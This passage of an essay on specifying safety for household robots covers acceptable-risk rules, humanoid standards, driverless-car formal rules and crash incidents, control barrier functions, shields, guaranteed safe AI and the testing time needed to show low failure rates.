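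Perrow's account suggests loosening the coupling. A kitchen robot could follow the rule "rinse the surface and wait ten minutes between any two cleaning products". This would greatly reduce the danger of mixing bleach with ammonia or vinegar, even if the designer knew about neither reaction. The only drawback is the added time, which a robot can usually spare.

The Berkeley findings are harder to apply in a home because it has no trained crew. The manufacturer could do part of the crew's job by collecting near-miss reports from every home and sending all its robots a new rule overnight. But a faulty update could spread just as quickly, so it would be safer to try each change on a few robots first.

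### How much risk to accept

Whoever approves a robot still has to decide how much residual risk to accept. Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the people responsible must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

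Suppose an ammonia sensor costs £20, and a million robots without one would cause five deaths over their working lives. Fitting the sensor to all of them would cost £20 million, or £4 million per death prevented. British authorities value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. The cost is about twice the benefit, which is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the maker should fit the sensor.

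This calculation needs a figure for the number of deaths, and none exists for a hazard nobody has thought of. The precautionary principle is meant for cases where the evidence is missing. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which concerns the environment, states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions of the principle put the burden of proof on whoever introduces the new technology.

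The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including the precaution itself, because inaction has risks too. If a regulator bans kitchen robots until somebody proves them safe, some frail people will go on climbing stools to reach high shelves, and some will fall. The Rio version avoids much of this objection because it calls only for cost-effective measures, but applying it requires estimating costs and benefits.

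A kitchen robot's specification can combine an acceptable-risk rule with precaution. The acceptable-risk rule suits broken plates and bruises, which are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to recover from. Poisoning and fire are irreversible, and a first model will have almost no record from which to estimate their likelihood. As a precaution, the maker can leave bleach and the stove out of the robot's domain until trials have produced better evidence. This restriction makes the robot only slightly less useful, unless the owner bought it to cook.

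### Standards for humanoid robots in 2026

Rules for industrial arms developed over decades of use, but humanoids are reaching the market before their standards are ready. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) found a similar lag in the research. Most of the 121 studies it reviewed dealt with physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or social effects.

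Older safety standards do not carry over to two-legged robots, partly because these robots have to balance. An emergency stop makes an ordinary robot arm safe by ending its hazardous movements, but a two-legged robot that loses power to its legs falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather, 2025) adds that current standards overlook untrained users and the emotional influence a humanlike machine can have on people.

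ISO is working on standards for both factory and household robots. Its draft for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, was at the committee stage in June 2026, according to ISO. The replacement for the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, whose scope includes robots for personal use, had reached its final draft. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that none of the five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots covered in a guide had been published as of September 2026.

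Other standards are coming out faster, though not all of them concern safety. A new international standard sets out how to test walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles (Jin, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, 2026). In August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including standards for safety and ethics as well as capability tests (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). By October the country had approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings (Gasgoo, *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots*, 2026).

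In Europe, the law will take effect before the technical detail is ready. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and recent changes to the AI Act's timetable do not delay it. The regulation requires makers to assess risks, including foreseeable hazards from a machine whose behaviour is designed to evolve after sale. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The EU recognised the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 in September 2026, but it did so under the Machinery Directive, which the regulation replaces.

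No harmonised standard yet fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid. Le Fil Robotique advises buyers to first decide where the robot will work, what it will do, with whom and in what conditions, because the same humanoid can fall under different standards on a production line and in a service job. A company that wants to sell a walking kitchen robot in Europe in early 2027 will have to define those uses and conditions itself and justify its own list of hazards.

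## How detailed are the rules of driverless cars, and what have they missed?

Driverless-car companies have spent years defining the conditions their cars operate in and the hazards they face. A car on a public street moves among children, cyclists and other drivers, and can't be fenced off from them. In some ways its job is easier to specify than a kitchen robot's, because it only has to drive, its makers have usually mapped the roads, and legislators and courts have refined traffic laws for over a century. Driverless cars have also driven far enough to show how well their rules work. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

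### Five rules and a safe distance

Besides obeying specific traffic laws, drivers have a general duty to take reasonable care not to hurt anyone, and courts work out what that means case by case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to express this duty in mathematics. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five rules:

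1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The list is only slightly longer than Asimov's and about as vague. But RSS goes on to define its terms as distances, speeds and accelerations. For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is:

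*d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B*

v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car will brake. (If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.) Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared.

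- The rear car travels 10 metres during its response time, plus 0.25 metres because it may be accelerating.
- It is then doing 21 metres per second and needs 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car needs 25 metres to stop.

The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. If the gap falls below that, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a theorem prover, but only for movement along the lane.

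A similar calculation for sideways movement defines "cut in" numerically, which the British Highway Code does not. It assumes that both cars drift toward each other during the response time and then stop drifting, and it requires a minimum gap between them at the end. The situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways.

The following-distance proof assumes that the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than B. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the safe gap should have been five metres longer. If it hits a stalled lorry and stops almost at once, the gap should have been about 65 metres. A car could allow for this by treating every vehicle ahead as already stationary, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set values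 such as B, because these determine which behaviour by other drivers a car may rule out.

Even with perfect parameter values, RSS does not guarantee that nobody gets hurt. A car with traffic on all sides cannot escape if another car swerves into it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is not to drive. The model therefore requires only that the car never cause an accident and that it try to compensate for other people's mistakes. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light, the car must brake if it has room to stop, even though it has priority, but it is not responsible if it is too close to stop.

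Adding to the five rules could make them worse. RSS lets a car work out a limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest one, so its duties never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a duty to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, but this could require a car to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### A traffic law with its exceptions

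A driverless car must also obey laws that have no formula. Researchers translate these into temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A Texas law about school buses shows how much work this can be. A driver who meets or overtakes a school bus that has stopped for students with its signals on must stop before reaching it. The driver must then wait until the bus moves off, its driver signals to go ahead, or the signals go off. One possible translation is:

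*Always: if B and not (E₁ or E₂), then H until (M or D or O).*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The car is approaching a school bus that has stopped for students with its signals on |
| E₁ | The bus is on a separate roadway |
| E₂ | The road is a divided, controlled-access highway, and the bus is in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross |
| H | The car is stopping, or has stopped, short of the bus |
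| M, D, O | The bus moves off; its driver signals to go ahead; the signals go off |

In standard temporal logic, "H until M" also means that M eventually happens. If the bus breaks down with its lights flashing, a car that waits behind it forever has broken the rule. The translator has to use a weaker "until" that allows endless waiting.

The law also relies on common sense about what is possible. A car doing 35 mph and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 31 metres to stop. If the signals come on when the car is 20 metres away, the formula requires it to stop in time, which it cannot do at that braking rate. The formula also needs a definition of "separate roadway", because Texas law specifies that a left-turn lane between the two directions is not enough to separate them. The formula still leaves out a police officer waving traffic through, which a different law covers.

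Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". They formalized a set of rules for dual carriageways, and wrote that nobody had yet produced a consistent set for any driving domain. *TR2MTL* (2024) lists hand translations of selected rules for motorways, junctions, overtaking and safe distances, and uses a language model to automate the translation. It notes that the simplest temporal logic can express the order of events but not how long they last, so a rule with a time limit needs a more expressive logic.

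*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes another use for the translated rules, combining them so that a program can find the ones that conflict. Somebody then has to decide which of the conflicting rules takes priority.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Rules can conflict even on ordinary journeys. If a van is parked in the lane, a car cannot both stay in its lane and reach its destination. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used on its cars. Each rule measures, as a number, how badly a possible course of action violates it, and the "rulebook" ranks the rules by priority.

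Suppose the rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to keep one metre from pedestrians, reach the destination without delay, and stay in lane. A pedestrian is walking past a parked van.

| Option | Shortfall in clearance | Delay | Distance out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 | 600 seconds | 0 |
| Drive round it now | 0.3 metres | 0 | 15 metres |
| Let the pedestrian pass, then drive round it | 0 | 8 seconds | 15 metres |

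The clearance rule forbids the car from driving round the van immediately. Under the delay rule, the car should then let the pedestrian pass before driving round. If staying in lane ranked above avoiding delay, the car would wait behind the van for ten minutes.

Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules can also be equal or incomparable. If the rules about delay and lanes were incomparable, the rulebook would not determine whether to wait for the van or drive round it, and the car would need some other way to choose. Leaving rules incomparable lets designers postpone a hard decision, but it creates a gap that may be difficult to notice.

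Under a strict ranking, the size of each violation also doesn't matter. Breaking the clearance rule by one centimetre counts as worse than an hour's delay, so a badly chosen minimum distance could leave a car stuck in a narrow street. Bremner and colleagues had the same problem with their robot governor.

### Uber: a pedestrian outside a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away. A car travelling at the same speed can respond and stop in about 65 metres, based on the figures from the RSS example.

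Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its type and its past movement. The design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it also discarded the record of her movement:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
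| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the road. When it finally predicted a collision, avoiding it required very hard braking, and in such cases the software was designed to wait one second in case of a false alarm. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber was relying on the operator to step in, but she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

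This omission was foreseeable. The median had a brick design that looked like a path, and signs telling people not to cross. A count three months later found 66 pedestrians on that stretch in 24 hours, although a concert probably raised the number. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified, and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

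### Cruise: pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit the pedestrian too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (Autoblog, 2023).

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled over or stayed put, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It misclassified the collision that led to the recall as a side impact, so the car pulled over. The specification already included staying put, but the test for when to do so failed for a person lying on the ground in front of the car. A kitchen robot programmed to back away from anything it bumps could have the same flaw. Backing away works after bumping a cupboard door,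 but it could drag a toddler whose sleeve has caught in the robot's arm.

Cruise searched its driving records and ran simulations for three weeks, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It updated the software so that a car in the same position would stay still. *ODI Resume* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, records that the agency also examined 1,113 reports of Cruise cars in conflict with pedestrians. Five involved collisions, three of which caused injuries. Cruise had stopped operating by the time the agency closed the case in January 2025.

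### Waymo: stopped school buses

Waymo's cars had a rule for stopping at school buses, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them stopped and then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software was also designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could therefore classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and move the car out of the way.

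Both features had been present for some time without causing this problem. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do, and the cars began classifying themselves as in the way. A designer who had reviewed the two features a year earlier might have found no problem with how they worked together. By mid-November, the 3,067 affected vehicles had received 12 citations but caused no collisions.

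Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November and filed a recall in December. After the update, staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way, the kind of ranking a rulebook makes explicit. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made updates.

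The ranking did not prevent every later failure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in Austin on 12 January for a bus picking up students. The car sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The rule about buses was adequate, but the rule for resolving doubt let the car proceed on one wrong answer.

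In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, says schools reported a total of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

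In Tempe, San Francisco and Austin, the right action was to brake or stay still. Uber's cars delayed hard braking to avoid false alarms, Cruise's pulled over to clear the road, and Waymo's made way for buses. These rules address real problems, since a car that stops for no reason can get hit from behind or block an ambulance. But each company had missed a case in which its rule should not apply. Three well-documented failures are not a representative sample, and the January incident had a different cause. Even so, they suggest a manageable check: designers could list every rule that can delay or end a stop, and work out when stopping should take priority. A kitchen robot's list might include resuming a task after a pause, moving out of someone's way, and ignoring a sensor that often gives false alarms.

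### Fewer crashes with incomplete rules

Despite these gaps, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Its comparison covers all 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
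| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have been in about 93 over the same distance. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was proportionally smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, but these include crashes in which another driver hit the back of a Waymo.

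The human figures come from police records for the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had earlier used similar benchmarks to analyse 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. It raises the human rate for injuries of any severity to allow for unreported crashes, but makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

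The comparison is limited to city streets in places with little snow and excludes freeways. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and it is hard to determine how many miles would prove a given level of safety. None of these limits seems likely to account for a 95% difference in serious crashes.

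Incomplete rules can therefore produce a much safer driver than the average person. Many crashes happen in common situations, such as crossing a junction, which designers have covered well. A machine can also follow its rules more reliably than human drivers, who have a fuller set of rules but often fail to follow them because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

But a rare omission can still matter a great deal in a large fleet. At its estimated rate, Cruise's fault would occur 3 to 27 times in the distance Waymo has driven. The higher estimate, one serious collision in 10 million miles, is nearly half the human rate of serious crashes in Waymo's comparison. A few omissions like that would cancel out the advantage over human drivers. Every car with the same software also has the same gap, so a mistake about the law on school buses affects the whole fleet instead of one driver. On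 the other hand, Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks.

A crash rate also leaves out violations that happened to hurt nobody. The school-bus incidents are not counted in Waymo's figures, yet NHTSA treats the behaviour as a safety defect. That seems right, because the law protects children who may run out from behind the bus, and a few dozen passes without a collision are weak evidence that passing is safe. An acceptable average crash rate does not excuse every gap in the car's rules, especially once the maker knows about it.

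How much safer a machine should be than a person depends partly on values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought society would expect driverless cars to cause a thousand times fewer deaths per hour than human drivers. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 20 times lower than the human rate. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a strong argument for accepting incomplete rules, provided the machine is safer than the people it replaces.

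Nobody can yet check that condition for a kitchen robot. Waymo could make its comparison because police record crashes and state agencies estimate how far people drive. A robot maker would need similar figures for people doing the same chores, but nobody records most burns, falls and broken glasses at home.

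## Can proof or testing show that nothing dangerous was left out?

A maker that cannot compare its kitchen robot with people could still try to show that the robot is safe before selling it, either by proof or by long enough testing. Both methods work well on hazards that somebody has named, but neither can show that nobody forgot one. A proof shows only that the robot meets its specification, so leaving out the rule about toxic gas makes the proof easier. A test shows only what the robot does in the conditions that occur during it.

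Formal verification, the kind of proof Dennis and colleagues gave for their governor, is usually infeasible for a large neural network. Engineers can instead put a small component between the network and the motors and prove properties of that component.

### A filter that overrides unsafe commands

Suppose a child is sitting in a high chair and the robot must stay at least half a metre away. If d is the robot's distance from the chair in metres, its safety margin is h = d − 0.5, and the rule holds as long as h is not negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a method that keeps h from going negative by limiting how fast it may shrink:

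*dh/dt ≥ −αh*

dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. Even if the robot approaches as fast as the condition allows, the margin after t seconds is its starting value times e^(−αt), which gets closer and closer to zero but never reaches it. The function h counts as a control barrier function if, in every state, the robot has at least one command available that meets the condition.

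When the robot drives straight at the chair, the margin shrinks at the robot's speed, so the speed may be at most α(d − 0.5). Suppose α is 1 per second and the planner keeps commanding 0.8 metres per second.

| Distance from chair | Margin h | Highest permitted speed | Speed the robot drives at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
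| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter carries out the permitted command closest to the planner's command. In *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), "closest" means the smallest squared difference between the two commands. The robot therefore moves freely until it is 1.3 metres away and then slows down. The guarantee would be the same even if the planner were a neural network that nobody understands.

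A smaller α makes the filter start slowing the robot farther away. It would start at 2.1 metres with an α of 0.5 per second, and at 0.7 metres with an α of 4 per second. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats this as a way to make the filter more permissive or make it intervene earlier. If a sensor error lets the robot get to 0.4 metres, h is −0.1, and the condition then requires the robot to back away at 0.1 metres per second or more. Ames and colleagues consider this recovery useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a real machine past the safety limit.

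The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a robot that needs room to brake, Ames and colleagues describe a way to build h, which is to set it to the smallest margin the robot would have if it started an emergency manoeuvre now. Braking from 0.8 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared takes 0.16 metres, so at 1.3 metres from the chair the margin is 0.64 metres instead of 0.8. Finding a suitable h is much harder for a robot with two arms and a pan of soup.

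A related safeguard called a shield can enforce rules about timing and order. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Once the inlet valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds. Water may flow in at up to 2 litres a second while none flows out. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

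To find such limits, a program starts with the states that break a rule. It adds every state from which the worst possible behaviour of the surroundings could force a violation, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield blocks only the actions that could lead into this set. Dennis and colleagues' governor could not look ahead like this, so it let its robot walk to a corner from which the robot could not save the second human.

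### When the surroundings differ from the model

The guarantee holds only if the surroundings behave as the model assumes. Suppose the robot must also stay half a metre from adults, and an adult one metre away is walking toward it at 0.8 metres per second. The gap is allowed to close at no more than 0.5 metres per second, so the robot has to back away at 0.3. But if the engineers modelled people as stationary, the filter lets the robot advance at 0.5, and the gap closes at 1.3 metres per second even though the filter still meets the condition that the engineers proved.

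Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their definitions. If the surroundings do something the model rules out, that counts as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in surroundings that fit the model. If a faulty inlet delivered 3 litres a second, a tank at 93 litres would reach 102 and overflow without contradicting the proof.

A barrier function also has to be written for a specific quantity. For toxic gas, that quantity could be the safe limit minus the concentration in the air. The robot would then need a gas sensor, and the engineers would need a formula for how each command changes the concentration. They will write that formula only if they have already thought of the gas.

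### Rules that no robot can satisfy

Suppose the robot has its back to a counter when the adult walks up. It has to retreat but can't, so no available command meets the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study filters that fail this way because a safety rule conflicts with the limits of the motors. For some simple systems, they can calculate in advance where the filter will always have a command to choose.

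The same problem can affect a whole specification. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose specification required it never to hit a wall. Engineers can use a program called a synthesiser to construct a controller directly from such a specification. In this case the synthesiser would report that no controller exists, because nothing in the specification prevented the walls from moving and hitting the robot. Adding the assumption that walls stay still solves the problem, but most people would not think to write it down.

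Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, distinguish two ways for a specification to be impossible. An unsatisfiable one fails however the surroundings behave, such as "fetch the flour from the pantry without leaving the kitchen" in a house where the pantry is down the hall. An unrealisable one can succeed, but the surroundings can prevent it. In their example, a robot must reach a goal, keep its camera on, and stay out of a certain room whenever it senses a person. If it senses a person all the time, it can wander through the other rooms forever without breaking a safety rule or reaching the goal. Their method finds a smallest set of conflicting requirements, which here leaves out the camera rule.

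A failure of this kind is useful because it reveals a missing assumption before anyone builds the robot. The designer of the kitchen robot might then replace "always stay half a metre from people" with "never move toward a person who is within half a metre", much as RSS requires a car not to cause collisions rather than never to be in one. But a synthesiser reports only specifications that are too strict to satisfy, so if the designer forgets to include ammonia, it produces a controller without any warning.

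### Why no program can check every robot

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, shows that no single program can determine, for every robot's software, whether the robot will always behave acceptably. He models a robot as a program that chooses each action based on everything it has sensed and done so far, and a standard of behaviour as a set of acceptable histories. The result then follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

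No program can correctly decide, for every robot program, whether the robot will ever do something dangerous. If such a checker existed, it would work on a robot that stands still while it runs some program P and pours bleach onto ammonia if P ever finishes. This robot is dangerous if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

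The theorem is a limited obstacle because a maker has to check only the robot it sells, and can design that robot to be easy to check. The checker may also return "don't know", and the maker can then simplify the design until it returns "yes". Jilk accepts that proofs about particular machines are possible, and that a robot that never acts is easy to prove safe. He suggests that a separate governor should be fairly simple to build and verify. It would not need a new proof each time the rest of the software learned something, but it would need revising if the robot got new sensors or motors. The robot must also be unable to tamper with it.

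Jilk's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people care about what happens to them, and rules about actions protect them only if somebody can predict what those actions will cause. He thinks trying to validate outcomes in the physical world is futile, and wants people to stop using words like "guarantee" when they discuss the safety of general AI.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent under strict definitions of those terms. Under these definitions, a safe system never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent one always matches or exceeds human ability. A kitchen robot can avoid this conflict by saying "I don't know" and leaving the job to its owner.

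### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending guarantees from single rules to powerful AI systems. Under this proposal, a world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

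They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, and they use bridges as a comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, since engineers achieved that rate without proving that no bridge could fall.

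Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. One of their examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". That phrase repeats most of Asimov's First Law and still doesn't define "harm", a word they acknowledge has disputed edge cases.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues against the proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that even a small modern AI model has billions of internal numbers, far too many for verification tools to handle. Filters and shields largely avoid this problem because they check the model's outputs. He also objects that the proposal only moves the difficulty, since somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer to spend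 the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Errors in the world model add up quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000 and the robot makes 500 decisions per job. The proof then guarantees at least a 99.5% chance that one job is safe, but only 16% for a year of daily jobs. The true chance would be higher, because most modelling errors hurt nobody, but the proof cannot establish how much higher.

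*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough for a proof that relies only on that limit. In a kitchen, engineers could assume that a toddler may run in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, or that any two cleaning products may react. The chemical assumption would protect people even from reactions the engineers had never heard of. The reply also recommends a monitor that compares predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler, more cautious backup when they differ.

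These are good answers, but the more a model allows the surroundings to do, the more likely it is that no useful behaviour satisfies the specification. A robot that assumes a toddler might run out from behind any cupboard will seldom move, for the same reason that the warehouse robot could not cope with moving walls. Proofs therefore seem practical for limits on speed, force and distance, where a cautious model still lets the robot do useful work, but nobody has shown how to do the same for "no harm".

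Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer can find an assumption such as "no two products react" in a list and remove it, but would have a much harder time finding it inside a trained network.

### Cheap proofs and the problem of what to prove

In 2024 the labour needed to write proofs was a serious objection to the whole idea. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves wrote that strong guarantees took highly specialised work even for fairly simple properties of software, and they hoped AI would take over much of it. AI systems can now write very long computer-checked proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports the best-known example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof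 of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

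A reader can trust the result without reading all 17 million lines, but must trust the checking program and understand the statement it checked. That statement fits in a sentence: every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before anyone could prove it.

No comparable sentence exists for "this robot is safe in a kitchen". Suppose an AI wrote a flawless proof that a robot never lets chlorine in the air exceed a safe limit. The proof would rule out dangerous levels of chlorine from mixing bleach with an acid. But the robot could still poison a family by mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces mainly chloramines, a different group of toxic gases.

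Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates disagree. If one draft limits chlorine and another limits all irritant gases, the AI could describe a kitchen full of chloramine and ask a person which draft is right. But if both drafts omit the same hazard, comparing them won't reveal it.

### How long a test has to last

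Testing has one big advantage over proof, which is that the surroundings are real and nobody has to model them. The difficulty is the amount of testing needed. If a machine fails at an average rate of λ per hour, and failures occur independently, the probability that it gets through T hours without one is

*e^(−λT).*

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below λ, testers must run the machine without a failure for so long that a machine failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05, where T is the length of the test, gives T = (ln 20)/λ, or about 3/λ.

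For cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12½ years of driving day and night at 25 mph. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's fleet had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026.

Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software so critical that it may fail only once in a billion hours. Testing one copy to that standard would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than 300 years.

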